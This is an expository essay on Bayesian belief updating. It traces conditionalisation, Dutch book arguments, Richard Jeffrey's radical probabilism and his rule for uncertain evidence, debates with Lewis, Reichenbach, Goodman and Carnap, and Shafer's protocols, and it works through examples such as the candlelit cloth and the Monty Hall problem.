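# Where updates come from: radical probabilism and the feedback that drives belief change

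## Beliefs as probabilities, and the question of what moves them

Bayesian epistemology is the part of philosophy that studies how a person's degrees of confidence in different claims should fit together and how they should change as evidence comes in. Its central rule for change, conditionalisation, takes existing beliefs and a newly learned proposition and returns revised beliefs. The proposition has to come from outside the rule, whether from a person's eyesight, a laboratory instrument, a friend's testimony or, in an engineered system, a designer's decision about which signals count as data.

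Philosophers have argued at length about the prior, the beliefs a person holds before the evidence arrives. The prior matters a great deal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, seeing a hundred black ravens makes the next raven more likely to be black under one consistent prior and less likely under another. Textbook cases usually just stipulate that someone has learned some evidence E. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher at Princeton, thought that this stipulation hid a problem. His view, radical probabilism, is that rational belief change needs neither certain evidence nor a fixed updating rule. It permits changes of mind that no certain observation explains, so its defenders must say where those changes come from, a question that conditionalisation seemed to have settled.

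### Credences, events and a one-bet Dutch book

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An agent assigns credences to propositions, also called events. Each proposition is a set of possibilities, taken from a full set that contains exactly one actual possibility. For example, "it rains tomorrow" is the set of all possibilities in which it rains tomorrow. The agent's event space is the collection of propositions to which the agent's credences apply, and it contains the negation of each of its members and the conjunction and disjunction of any two. A partition is a list of propositions, called its cells, exactly one of which must be true, such as "it rains tomorrow" and "it does not rain tomorrow".

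Credences are coherent if they obey the probability axioms. The axioms require that no credence is negative, that a proposition true in every possibility gets credence 1, and that if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B.

The best-known argument for coherence uses bets. It assumes that an agent with credence 0.6 in a proposition regards 60 cents as a fair price to buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the proposition is true. Suppose an agent's credence in "either it rains tomorrow or it does not" is only 0.95. The agent will then sell, for 95 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The sentence must be true, so the agent collects 95 cents, pays out $1 and loses 5 cents whatever the weather. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss, and here a single bet is enough. As Hájek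 stresses in *Dutch Book Arguments*, the argument also needs a converse theorem, that no Dutch book can be made against betting prices that obey the probability axioms. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved this independently in 1955. Without the theorem, coherent agents might be just as exploitable as incoherent ones.

The agent could, of course, decline to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also covers the reverse case, in which the agent buys the same bet at 95 cents instead of selling it and is guaranteed a gain. The argument is therefore hard to read as a warning about money, and many of its defenders treat the sure loss as a symptom of credences that do not fit together. On either reading, the argument concerns credences held at one time. An agent whose credence in rain is 0.3 on Monday and 0.8 on Tuesday may be coherent on both days, and the axioms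 alone do not restrict the change. Dutch books with bets placed at different times need further assumptions.

### One update, worked through

Conditional probability connects the credences of one day to those of the next. The probability of H given E, written P(H|E), is the share of E's probability that falls on possibilities where H is also true:

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is greater than 0.

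This is the ratio formula. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti also interpreted P(H|E) as the fair price of a bet on H that the parties call off, with a refund, if E turns out false. Both the formula and the bet describe what the agent now thinks about H on the supposition that E is true, whether or not the agent ever learns E.

Conditionalisation is a policy for updating credences. When the agent learns E with certainty, it sets its new credence in each H to the old conditional probability P(H|E), its earlier credence in H on the supposition that E is true.

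Suppose a collector thinks that a painting is genuine with credence 0.75, which is odds of 3:1. A laboratory offers a pigment test. The collector believes that a genuine painting would pass with probability 0.6 and a forgery with probability 0.3. Let H be "the painting is genuine" and E "the painting passes". The test is run on four possibilities:

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after a pass |
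|---|---|---|
| Genuine, passes | 0.450 | 0.857 |
| Genuine, fails | 0.300 | 0 |
| Forgery, passes | 0.075 | 0.143 |
| Forgery, fails | 0.175 | 0 |

When the painting passes, the two possibilities in which it fails drop to zero. The other two add up to 0.525, so the collector divides each by 0.525 to make the total 1 again. Their ratio is still 6 to 1.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false, here 0.6 to 0.3, or 2:1. Bayes' theorem then takes the form

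posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

and 3:1 times 2:1 gives 6:1, a credence of about 0.857. Only the ratio matters. Had the two probabilities of a pass been 0.06 and 0.03, the collector would have ended in the same place.

The collector in this example already had prior odds and opinions about how likely genuine paintings and forgeries are to pass the test. Only the proposition that the painting had passed came from outside, and the collector took it as certain.

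### Five assumptions and a short derivation

The orthodox Bayesian picture of belief change combines five assumptions:

1. Beliefs change over time.
2. At each time, the agent's credences are coherent.
3. Only observations change beliefs.
4. When an agent observes something, the proposition observed gets credence 1.
5. Conditional probabilities given the observed proposition are the same after the observation as before it. This condition is called rigidity.

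Jeffrey accepted that beliefs change and that they should be coherent at any given time. He rejected the other three as general requirements, though each may hold on a particular occasion.

Two of these, certainty and rigidity, are enough to yield conditionalisation once coherence is in place. Let P be the agent's credences before the change and Q the credences after it. Certainty means that Q(E) = 1. Rigidity means that Q(H|E) = P(H|E) for every H. Since Q is coherent, the new credence in H splits into two parts:

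Q(H) = Q(H and E) + Q(H and not-E).

The second part is zero, because Q(not-E) = 0. By the ratio formula the first part equals Q(H|E) × Q(E), which is just Q(H|E), because Q(E) = 1. Rigidity allows us to replace Q(H|E) with P(H|E). So

Q(H) = P(H|E),

and this is conditionalisation. The implication runs the other way as well. If Q comes from P by conditionalising on E, then Q(E) = P(E|E) = 1, and a line of algebra recovers rigidity. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, states the result as an equivalence and remarks that a reader can prove it on the back of an envelope. He drew a deflationary moral from it. Where both conditions hold, coherence alone makes conditionalisation correct, and where either fails, nothing justifies it.

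Jeffrey (2004), in *Probability Dynamics; Collaboration*, notes that certainty about the data, the more conspicuous of the two conditions, is not enough without the other. If someone draws a card from a pack and sees the king of hearts, they become certain that the card is red. But conditionalising on "the card is red" would give the king of hearts a probability of 1/26, which is absurd for someone looking straight at it. Rigidity has failed because the probability that the card is the king of hearts, given that it is red, has gone from 1/26 to 1. Many propositions become certain at once, and conditionalising on different ones gives different answers. Conditionalising on "the card is a heart", for example, gives 1/13.

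The natural repair is to conditionalise on everything the person has learned, in this case that the card is the king of hearts. This often works, but *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) describes a case where it less clearly works. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and the question is whether all three land heads. A person then learns that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads. The prior probability of three heads was 1/8 and that of the news was 3/4, so conditionalisation gives 1/6. That is right if the person reads a sign announcing only that the two coins did not both land tails. If the person instead sees one of the two coins land heads, without being able to tell whose it is, and does not see the other, the probability of three heads is 1/4, because the unseen coin and Cleo's each still have an even chance of heads. In both versions the person becomes certain that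 Al's coin or Betty's landed heads, but the probabilities conditional on that proposition stay the same only in the version with the sign.

An orthodox Bayesian can reply that the onlooker learned something more specific, namely that the coin on the left landed heads, and that conditionalising on this also gives 1/4. Yablo allows that there is nothing definitively wrong with this reply. But he objects that one can nearly always find a richer proposition that gives the desired answer after the fact, and that a rule applied this way gives little guidance to someone still deciding what to believe. The reply is fair in this example, since the richer proposition is easy to state, but it makes the answer depend on the choice of proposition, which the rule does not settle.

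### The assumption that the derivation leaves out

The derivation assumes only that the old and new credences are each coherent and that certainty and rigidity hold. It doesn't assume that only observations change beliefs, or even that E is an observation. If a blow to the head made someone certain of E without changing any probability conditional on E, the derivation would still be valid.

The claim that beliefs should change only in response to observations is therefore a separate and much broader assumption, because it covers every change in belief, while the derivation covers only a single change that meets two conditions. Suppose a meteorologist conditionalises faultlessly on each day's readings, except on Sundays, when she takes no readings but works through the equations again and sometimes changes her view of the coming winter. The derivation does not show that these Sunday changes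 are mistaken. That conclusion requires the further assumption about observations.

Standard statements of the rule assume that premise without argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that credences ought to change "by and only by" conditionalisation on new evidence. Without the words "and only", the rule would not cover cases where no evidence arrives, and so would not forbid arbitrary changes of mind. Bayesians usually handle these cases by treating an agent who receives no evidence as having learned a logical truth. A logical truth rules out no possibility, so conditionalising on it changes nothing, and the agent must keep the same credences.

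This remedy makes some changes of belief that seem reasonable count as mistakes. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails the anomalous advance of Mercury's perihelion, the point on the planet's orbit closest to the Sun. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for at least fifty years. Einstein made no new observation, yet he became more confident in the theory, surely with good reason. On the usual reading of conditionalisation, this was a mistake. Some Bayesians, including Jeffrey, have answered that Einstein learned a logical fact, that the theory entails the old data, and could conditionalise on it. But then his earlier credence in that fact must have been below 1, and standard coherence requires credence 1 in every logical truth. This defence keeps the claim that only new information changes beliefs, but it has to loosen the requirement of coherence and count the result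 of a calculation as an observation.

### Three questions about the input

The derivation of conditionalisation assumes that the input is a proposition already in the agent's event space, with a credence above zero, and that it becomes certain while the agent's credences conditional on it stay fixed. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes Jeffrey as holding that conditioning is appropriate when contact with the environment makes the agent certain of something new and leaves conditional beliefs unchanged. How often those conditions hold, and whether a rational agent must arrange for them to hold, are disputed.

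Conditionalisation does not determine which proposition an agent updates on. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides an update into two stages. The evidence proposition first jumps to probability 1 without any inference, and then the agent conditionalises on it. The rule governs only the second stage. Suppose a security camera is connected to a program that keeps credences. The program might receive as certain that there is a person at the door, that the camera's software has reported a person, or that the pixels had certain values. Conditionalisation works equally well with any of these, but the choice affects which errors the program can later correct. If the program takes the person at the door as certain, no later conditionalisation can lower that credence, whereas a program that starts from the camera's report can still lower it on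 evidence that the camera is unreliable.

Jeffrey argues that an input of another kind can also be justified, using an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. Someone plays a recording of Shakespeare, knowing that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinking the two about equally likely. On hearing the voice, the listener raises their credence in Gielgud from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Definite features of the sound caused and justified this change, but the listener cannot put them into a sentence, and would not recognise the sentence if someone else wrote it. Jeffrey writes that "the senses are not telegraph lines" on which the world sends sentences for us to condition on. In his view, the listener has good reason to be fairly sure that the reader is Gielgud, and is not irrational for being unable to state it.

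This seems right about voices, faces and handwriting, but it means that these updates are harder to check. Anyone who knows the collector's old credences and is told that the painting passed can work out the 6:1 and catch a mistake. The listener's old credences aren't enough for someone else to tell whether 0.9 was the right credence or whether 0.7 would have been better.

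## 1946 to 1965: certain evidence and Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence

The listener in Jeffrey's example becomes fairly sure that the reader is Gielgud, but cannot state anything known for certain that would explain the change. Earlier theories of probability could not easily handle such a case. John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), held that how strongly a person should believe a proposition depends on its relation to what the person knows for certain. Frank Ramsey objected, in a passage that Jeffrey quotes, that thinking one perceives or remembers something, without being sure, seems to give "some ground for believing it". Ramsey gave no rule for how much ground, or for how the person's other beliefs should then change. Twenty years later the American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the best-known defence of the opposite view, that uncertain beliefs must rest on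 certain ones.

### Lewis's argument for certain foundations

Lewis wrote in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain." He started from the idea that a probability is always relative to some grounds. Rain, for example, is probable given dark clouds. If the clouds are only probable, perhaps because the window is dirty, then their probability depends on further grounds, which may also be only probable. Lewis thought this chain had to end in something certain, because otherwise nothing in it would have a definite probability.

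Lewis held that experience makes us certain of how things appear, and that beliefs about physical objects are at best probable in light of those certainties. Someone who seems to see a flight of granite steps can be wrong about the steps. But on Lewis's account, they cannot be wrong that they see what looks like a flight of granite steps, unless they are lying or have picked the wrong words. He called what is certain in experience the given.

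Lewis also worried that probabilities would shrink towards zero along a chain of statements that never reaches a certainty. For example, if each statement has probability 0.9 if the next one is true, multiplying along the chain gives about 0.35 after ten links and 0.005 after fifty.

### Reichenbach's and Goodman's replies

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science who held that all knowledge of the world is probable, pointed out that this multiplication leaves something out. A statement A may still be true when its ground B is false, so its probability has two parts:

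P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not-B) × P(not-B).

Suppose that each statement has probability 0.9 if the next is true and 0.3 if the next is false. The probabilities along an endless chain then settle at 0.75, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Even in a chain of ten links, the last statement hardly affects the first, which has probability 0.752 if the last is certainly true and 0.745 if it is certainly false. Lewis challenged Reichenbach to produce an endless chain that gives a probability other than zero. Reichenbach died in 1953 without doing so, and Jeanne Peijnenburg and David Atkinson met the challenge on his behalf in 2011.

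The calculation answers the worry about products, but it takes the figures 0.9 and 0.3 as given. It also does not connect the chain to the world, since probabilities can fit together perfectly and still describe a world that does not exist. Lewis made a similar complaint in 1952, when *The Philosophical Review* published papers by all three philosophers. He wrote that Reichenbach seemed to think probabilities could stand up by leaning against one another, whereas Lewis thought they would all fall down unless some could stand alone.

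Reichenbach's paper *Are Phenomenal Reports Absolutely Certain?* argued that reports about appearances are not certain. One such report makes others more or less likely, so later reports can count against an earlier one, which means the earlier one was never beyond doubt.

Nelson Goodman's *Sense and Certainty* conceded more to Lewis. Goodman agreed that statements cannot all get their credibility from one another, so some must have credibility of their own before any inference begins. But he saw no reason why that credibility had to be complete. He wrote that our having probable knowledge "implies no certainty but only initial credibility". For example, someone might report that a patch of colour looks blue, then that it looks green, and then that its appearance has not changed. They would have to withdraw one of these reports, even though all three concern only how things look.

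Lewis could answer that each report was certain when it was made and that the clash comes from faulty memory. But that answer makes the certainties nearly useless as foundations, because anyone who draws a conclusion from a past appearance relies on a memory of it, and Lewis himself allowed memories only a presumption of truth.

Goodman's position seems the strongest of the three. It keeps Lewis's persuasive point that something besides the fit between beliefs has to change them, but drops the demand for certainty. It lacked an account of how a statement with partial credibility should affect credences in other statements.

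### Carnap and total evidence

Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic had exact rules, but they required evidence in the form of sentences. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap defined a function c(h, e), the degree to which evidence e confirms hypothesis h. For Carnap, a statement that c(h, e) equals 0.8 is a truth of logic, so it does not by itself determine how confident anyone should be in h. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient's blood test was positive and that the patient takes a drug that often causes false positives. The doctor may correctly calculate a high degree of confirmation from the test result alone, but it would be foolish to act on that figure because it leaves out the drug.

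Carnap therefore added the requirement of total evidence, under which a person applying inductive logic must use all the evidence available to them. In *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (1955), he distinguished statistical probability from inductive probability, in which a judgment is relative to all the relevant information. He wanted the theory to serve in practical life as well as in science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he regarded inductive logic as "a guide to life", and in later work treated its probability functions as functions of rational credibility.

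The requirement specifies how much evidence to include, but presupposes that the evidence comes as a sentence. Since any sentence has degree of confirmation 1 on itself, the calculation treats the evidence sentence as certain. Carnap did not need Lewis's view that reports of appearances are immune to error, but a person who had only a doubtful glimpse of something still had to find a sentence to use as e.

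Jeffrey replied that the obvious candidate, the conjunction of everything the person has just become certain of, often leaves too much out. After the recording starts, the listener may be certain that it has started, that the voice is a man's and that the words are Shakespeare's, but none of this favours Gielgud over Olivier as the speaker.

### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey took up uncertain evidence in his Princeton dissertation, *Contributions to the Theory of Inductive Probability* (1957), and set out the resulting rule in a book, *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The rule applies when experience changes someone's credences across a partition without making any cell certain. Let p be the old credences, q the new ones, and E₁, …, Eₙ the cells, each with a positive old credence. Exactly one cell is true, so the coherence of q requires that

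q(H) = q(H and E₁) + … + q(H and Eₙ).

By the ratio formula, each term q(H and Eᵢ) equals q(Eᵢ) × q(H|Eᵢ). (If a cell's new credence is zero, its term is zero and drops out.) Now suppose that rigidity holds for every cell, so that q(H|Eᵢ) = p(H|Eᵢ). Substituting the old conditional probabilities for the new ones gives

q(H) = q(E₁)p(H|E₁) + … + q(Eₙ)p(H|Eₙ).

This is Jeffrey's rule, which gives the cells of a partition new probabilities and leaves all probabilities conditional on those cells unchanged. Its derivation is the same as the earlier one for conditionalisation, but without the premise of certainty. If one cell's new probability is 1, the terms for the other cells are zero and the rule reduces to conditionalisation. *The Value of Knowledge* points out that, for a partition into a proposition and its negation, the rule's two extreme cases are conditionalising on the proposition and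 conditionalising on its negation.

Jeffrey claimed that his rule, like conditionalisation, is correct only when its condition holds, which for his rule is rigidity. Later writers proved that, by several measures of the distance between two sets of credences, the rule makes the smallest change compatible with rigidity and the new cell probabilities. Jeffrey found these results interesting but denied that they justified the rule, which he thought needed no such support.

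Rigidity is plausible in the voice example. The listener thinks it likely that the reader loved Vivien Leigh if he is Olivier and unlikely if he is Gielgud, and the sound of the voice bears on neither opinion. As the listener becomes more confident that the reader is Gielgud, their credence that the reader loved her falls, but only because the weights on the two opinions have changed.

### The cloth by candlelight

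In the best-known illustration in *The Logic of Decision*, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It seems to be green, though it might be blue or, very improbably, violet. The person thinks the cloth is twice as likely to sell if it is violet as if it is green or blue.

| Colour | Credence before | Credence after | Probability of a sale, given the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
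| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

Before the person looks at the cloth, the probability of a sale is 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42. It drops entirely because the candlelight has made violet, the colour most likely to sell, improbable. The person isn't certain of any colour, and may change their mind again after looking in daylight. If they had conditionalised on "the cloth is green", the probability of a sale would have been 0.40, and conditionalising on what they saw later could not have lowered their credence in green.

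The calculation is correct only if the candlelight showed the person nothing else relevant to the sale. If they also noticed moth holes, a sale would be less likely whatever the colour, so the last column would change and 0.42 would be too high. Jeffrey calls rigidity "the ghost of the defunct condition of total evidence". Rigidity will usually fail if the person has learned something relevant that the new colour credences do not capture, so the rigidity condition serves part of the purpose of Carnap's requirement.

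Rigidity is formally easy to satisfy. The example has six finest possibilities, since each colour may go with a sale or no sale. If the person takes these six as the cells, rigidity holds automatically, because each cell already settles whether the cloth sells. But then they must supply all six new probabilities, and the rule returns them unchanged. Jeffrey says that to use the finest partition "is simply to start over from scratch". The rule is useful only when a person can state how an experience changes the probabilities of a few cells and use their old conditional probabilities to work out the rest.

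### Is there always a certain sensory proposition?

A defender of conditionalisation can reply that the person had a visual experience before their credences in the colours changed, and that they are certain of that experience. On this view, they should conditionalise on a proposition such as "the cloth looked like this", and their credences in the colours will shift as a result. Lewis similarly retreated from the granite steps to the appearance of granite steps.

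As mathematics, the reply works. Let L be the proposition that the cloth looked exactly as it did. Suppose that before the look the person gave L a probability of 0.56 if the cloth was green, 0.20 if it was blue and 0.03 if it was violet, and thought that, once the colour was settled, L had no bearing on a sale. The prior probability of L is then

0.30 × 0.56 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.24.

Conditionalising on L gives green 0.168/0.24 = 0.70, blue 0.060/0.24 = 0.25 and violet 0.012/0.24 = 0.05. The probability of a sale is again 0.42. The same construction works for any Jeffrey update on a finite partition whose cells all started with positive credence. Nobody can therefore rule out, from the credences alone, that a person conditionalised on some richer proposition.

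But the three likelihoods were found by working backwards, using the ratio 56 to 20 to 3 because it turns the old colour credences into the new ones. To update on L, the person would have needed a credence in it, and in its combinations with the colours, before they saw the cloth. Jeffrey argues in *The Logic of Decision* that they need not have had any such credences. They may have no attitude to such a proposition, and English may have no sentence for it. He considers the description that the cloth looked green, or possibly blue, or conceivably violet, but finds it too vague to support such exact conditional probabilities. He concludes that the best available account of the experience is its effect on the person's credences.

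Pointing inwardly and saying "I am having this experience" does not help. The person may be certain of it, but they could not have had that experience in mind the day before, so they had no conditional probabilities ready for it. A defender can reply that this is a human limitation and that an ideal reasoner would have considered every possible look of the cloth in advance. That ideal is coherent, but it answers a different question. It describes how the person would have responded with a much larger event space, not how someone with ordinary powers of description should respond to a glimpse, so it does not make the person's actual shift from 0.30 to 0.70 a mistake.

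### The boundary between inner and outer

Jeffrey later attacked the picture behind the sensory reply, which draws a sharp boundary between an outer world the agent can only guess about and an inner record the agent reads without error. The physiology of sight gives the attack some force. Light reaches the retina, the optic nerve carries a signal to the visual cortex, and further processing follows before the person judges that the cloth is green. Each stage can introduce errors. The person has no certain beliefs about the state of their retina, and even the judgment that the cloth looks greenish comes after a great deal of interpretation, so it is hard to name a stage that produces a perfectly reliable sentence.

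The objection to this is that updating has to start somewhere. Whatever part of a person does the revising, some signal reaches it and makes a difference, even if there was noise at earlier stages. This seems right, and Jeffrey's attack does not remove every boundary. But the objection shows only that there is a point of entry. It does not show that the agent becomes certain of a proposition about the signal, or has any beliefs about the signal at all. The signal might directly shift the credences in green, blue and violet.

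Jeffrey has the better of the argument against Lewis on this point, although he answers a slightly different question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science*, Jeffrey showed how to readjust probabilities on uncertain evidence, which Lewis thought impossible. But Lewis also wanted to know what entitles a person to the probabilities that the readjustment starts from. Jeffrey's rule gives the consequences of assigning green a credence of 0.70, but does not determine whether 0.70 was a reasonable response to the candlelight. Jeffrey's mature view, which *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes as antifoundationalist, is that probabilistic judgment is basic and does not reduce to anything more certain.

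### Carnap's objection and the missing input

Carnap, who had taught Jeffrey at Chicago, saw a difficulty with the new cell probabilities almost at once. They exchanged letters about Jeffrey's dissertation between June 1957 and March 1958 (archive folder *Copies of Correspondence with Carnap regarding Jeffrey's PhD Thesis*, 1957), and notes by both survive with a draft called *On Changing One's Betting Function* (1958). Wagner reports in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* that one of Carnap's central points in the letters was that the new cell probabilities depend on all the evidence a person has, including whatever the old ones were based on, so they don't represent what the person learned from the latest experience alone.

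The cloth shows why this matters. A second person takes the same look in the same light, but a supplier has told them to expect violet. Their prior credences are 0.05 for green, 0.30 for blue and 0.65 for violet. If the look favours the three colours in the same ratio of 56 to 20 to 3, this person ends with about 0.26 for green, 0.56 for blue and 0.18 for violet. It would be wrong to tell them to adopt 0.70 for green because that is what the candlelight showed. The figure of 0.70 combines the candlelight with the first person's earlier opinion. (For the same reason, two Jeffrey updates that impose fixed cell probabilities can give different results when their order changes.)

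Jeffrey's rule therefore assumes that the person has already weighed the new experience against everything they believed before, at least as far as the colours are concerned. One would have expected a theory of learning from experience to be mostly about that weighing. Jeffrey was open about this, and his later statement of the rule takes the old and new credences as given and requires only that they be related by the formula. A person who moves from 0.30 to 0.70 because of the candlelight meets that requirement, and so does one who moves by the same amount because they have promised a customer green cloth and want to keep the promise.

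## 1967 to 2003: the case for conditionalisation and what it assumes about evidence

Jeffrey's rule leaves open how a person arrives at the new probabilities of the cells. In conditionalisation, the old credences and the proposition learned determine every new credence, but the derivation relied on rigidity, which the probability axioms do not imply. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out this gap in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). The axioms apply only to credences held at one time, so someone whose P(H|E) was 0.6 yesterday can learn E and have credence 0.5 in H today without violating them. Calling the change a mistake requires the further premise that a person who learns E should adopt the old P(H|E) as the new credence in H. Hacking called this premise the dynamic assumption.

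The gap was fairly new. In 1738 Abraham de Moivre, who wrote about games of chance, multiplied the probability of one event by the probability of a second "when the first shall have been consider'd as having happen'd". The second probability was a betting price in the new situation after the first event. In the mid-twentieth century mathematicians turned the ratio formula into a definition, and P(H|E) became a quantity that anyone could calculate before learning whether E was true. The statistician Glenn Shafer traces this history in *Comment* (2021). The earliest text he found that treats conditioning as something a person does to probabilities dates from 1957.

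### Lewis's bets

The philosopher David Lewis devised a betting argument for the dynamic assumption. It first appeared in print in Paul Teller's *Conditionalization and observation* (1973), which acknowledges that "the argument is entirely his". Lewis published his own version only in 1999.

Suppose an agent has P(E) = 0.5 and P(H|E) = 0.6, but plans to have credence 0.5 in H after learning E. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells the agent two bets at prices that are fair by the agent's own credences. The first costs 60 cents and returns $1 if H is true, with a refund if E is false. The second costs 5 cents and returns 10 cents if E is true. If the agent then learns E, the bookmaker buys the first bet back for 50 cents, which the agent now considers a fair price.

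| Agent's gain or loss, in cents | E is true | E is false |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the conditional bet | −60 | 0, after the refund |
| Sells it back | +50 | no sale |
| Side bet on E | +5 | −5 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

The agent loses 5 cents whatever happens. H does not appear in the table because the agent no longer holds a bet on it. In general, the loss is P(E) multiplied by the gap between P(H|E) and the planned credence, here 0.5 × 0.10. If the agent had planned to move to 0.7, the bookmaker would have taken the other side of each bet.

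Lewis's argument goes further than de Finetti's account of conditional bets. De Finetti showed how the price of such a bet must relate to the agent's other prices at the start. But Shafer (2010), in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, points out that de Finetti only asserted that the price should stay the same once the agent learns E and nothing more.

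A construction in the same paper helps explain why an agent who conditionalises is safe from a sure loss. After learning E, such an agent will pay 60 cents for a $1 bet on H. The agent could have got the same result at the start by buying a $1 bet on "H and E" for 30 cents and selling, also for 30 cents, a bet that pays 60 cents if E is true. Together these two bets cost nothing. The agent neither gains nor loses if E is false, loses 60 cents if E is true and H is false, and gains 40 cents if both are true. Any later bet therefore matches some combination of earlier ones, and coherent credences at one time do not allow a sure loss. The match depends on the bettors learning E and "nothing more". If they also learn something else that affects how much they want to stake, nobody could have placed the matching bets at the start. Shafer notes that de Finetti himself thought people usually learn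 something else relevant along with E.

### What the bookmaker has to know

The argument applies to an agent in a rather special position:

1. There is a known partition of possible lessons, and the agent will learn whichever one is true.
2. When the lesson arrives, the agent is certain which one it is.
3. The agent has a plan that assigns new credences to each lesson, and the bookmaker knows the plan.

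If E is true but the agent does not learn it, the bookmaker has no chance to buy the first bet back at 50 cents. The agent still holds that bet, and if H is true makes 40 cents on it and 5 cents on the side bet. The loss is no longer certain, so the argument does not apply to a proposition that could be true without the agent learning it. Arguments for conditionalisation based on the accuracy of credences instead of betting losses usually start from a known partition as well.

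Lewis also assumed that whatever the agent becomes certain of is true. Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, remarks that most people would reject this assumption. The security program that is certain there is a person at the door will sometimes be wrong. The philosopher Michael Rescorla proved a version of the theorem without the assumption in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022), and Pettigrew derived the same version from a more general result. In the example above, the assumption is unnecessary if the bookmaker buys back both bets, at the agent's new prices, as soon as the agent has updated. An agent who has become certain of E sells them for 50 and 10 cents, and one who has become certain that E is false sells them for 60 cents and nothing. Either way, the agent receives 60 cents for bets that cost 65, so the loss is certain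 whether or not the agent is right about E. Rescorla later extended the result to propositions with an initial probability of zero, in *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*.

The requirement that the agent have a plan is harder to remove. Suppose the agent has no plan and, after learning E, might have a credence in H of either 0.5 or 0.7. The bookmaker has to decide at the start whether to sell the conditional bet or buy it. If the bookmaker sells it for 60 cents and the agent's credence turns out to be 0.5, the bookmaker can buy it back for 50 cents and make money. But if the credence is 0.7, the bookmaker would have to pay 70 cents, and the agent could sell both bets for a total of 80 cents, 15 more than they cost. No set of bets placed at the start guarantees the bookmaker a profit, since the bookmaker cannot tell which credence the agent will adopt.

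The bets penalise only agents who already have a plan of the wrong kind, so they do not show that a rational agent ought to have a plan for every lesson, though having one may be good advice. Lewis argues convincingly that someone who adopts a rule for a known partition of lessons should adopt conditionalisation. Jeffrey could accept this, because he denied only that everyone must have a rule and that every change of belief starts from such a partition. Philosophers also still disagree about which agents the argument applies to. In *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, McNamara and Zhang defend some intuitive credences about statements of the form "if A, then B" that appear to conflict with conditionalisation and so to expose an agent to a Dutch book.

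### Protocols

Shafer examined the first item on the list, the known partition of lessons, in *Conditional Probability* (1985). He argued that conditioning on a proposition is justified only relative to a protocol, a rule that fixes which propositions a learner might be told in which circumstances. Nobody had to state the protocol in de Moivre's games, because the players watched the cards or dice come in a known order, and that order determined what anyone could have learned at each stage.

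Shafer pictures a protocol as a branching tree. Suppose a learner will make three yes-or-no observations in a fixed order. There are 8 possible sequences of answers and 256 events, since any set of sequences counts as an event. But the tree has only 15 points (one at the start, then 2, 4 and 8), and the learner's evidence always corresponds to one of them. The event "exactly two of the answers were yes" has a probability, though under this protocol the learner never learns only that. The ratio formula still gives probabilities conditional on it, but Shafer thinks it is an illusion that one can therefore update on any event.

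A card puzzle shows how much the protocol can matter. Neufeld and Finnestad report in *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners* that Shafer used it to argue for bringing protocols back into probability theory. A player draws two cards from a pack of four: the ace of spades, the ace of hearts, the two of spades and the two of hearts. An opponent then learns that the hand contains the ace of spades. Three of the six possible hands contain that card, and one of the three has both aces, so conditioning gives a probability of 1/3 for two aces. This is correct if the opponent asked, "Do you have the ace of spades?" But the rules might instead make the player name the suit of an ace in the hand, tossing a coin to choose if there are two. A player with both aces then says "spades" only half the time, while a player with the ace of spades and a two always says it. The opponent who hears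 "spades" learns the same fact about the hand as before, but the probability of two aces is now 0.5/(0.5 + 1 + 1), or 1/5.

### The Monty Hall problem, worked twice

The best-known example of this kind comes from a television game show. There is a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the other two. The contestant thinks the car is equally likely to be behind any of the three doors, and picks door 1. The host, Monty Hall, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. He then offers the contestant the chance to switch to door 2.

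One calculation conditions on "a goat is behind door 3", which has probability 2/3. The car is behind door 1 in half of those cases and behind door 2 in the other half, so each door now has probability 1/2 and switching makes no difference.

The other calculation conditions on "the host opened door 3". It depends on the host's protocol, which the usual version of the problem doesn't fully state. Assume that he always opens a door other than the contestant's, never reveals the car, and chooses at random when he has a choice. If the car is behind door 1, he can open either of the other doors, so he opens door 3 with probability 1/2. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3.

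| Car behind | Before | Host opens door 3 with probability | Given "a goat is behind door 3" | Given "the host opened door 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

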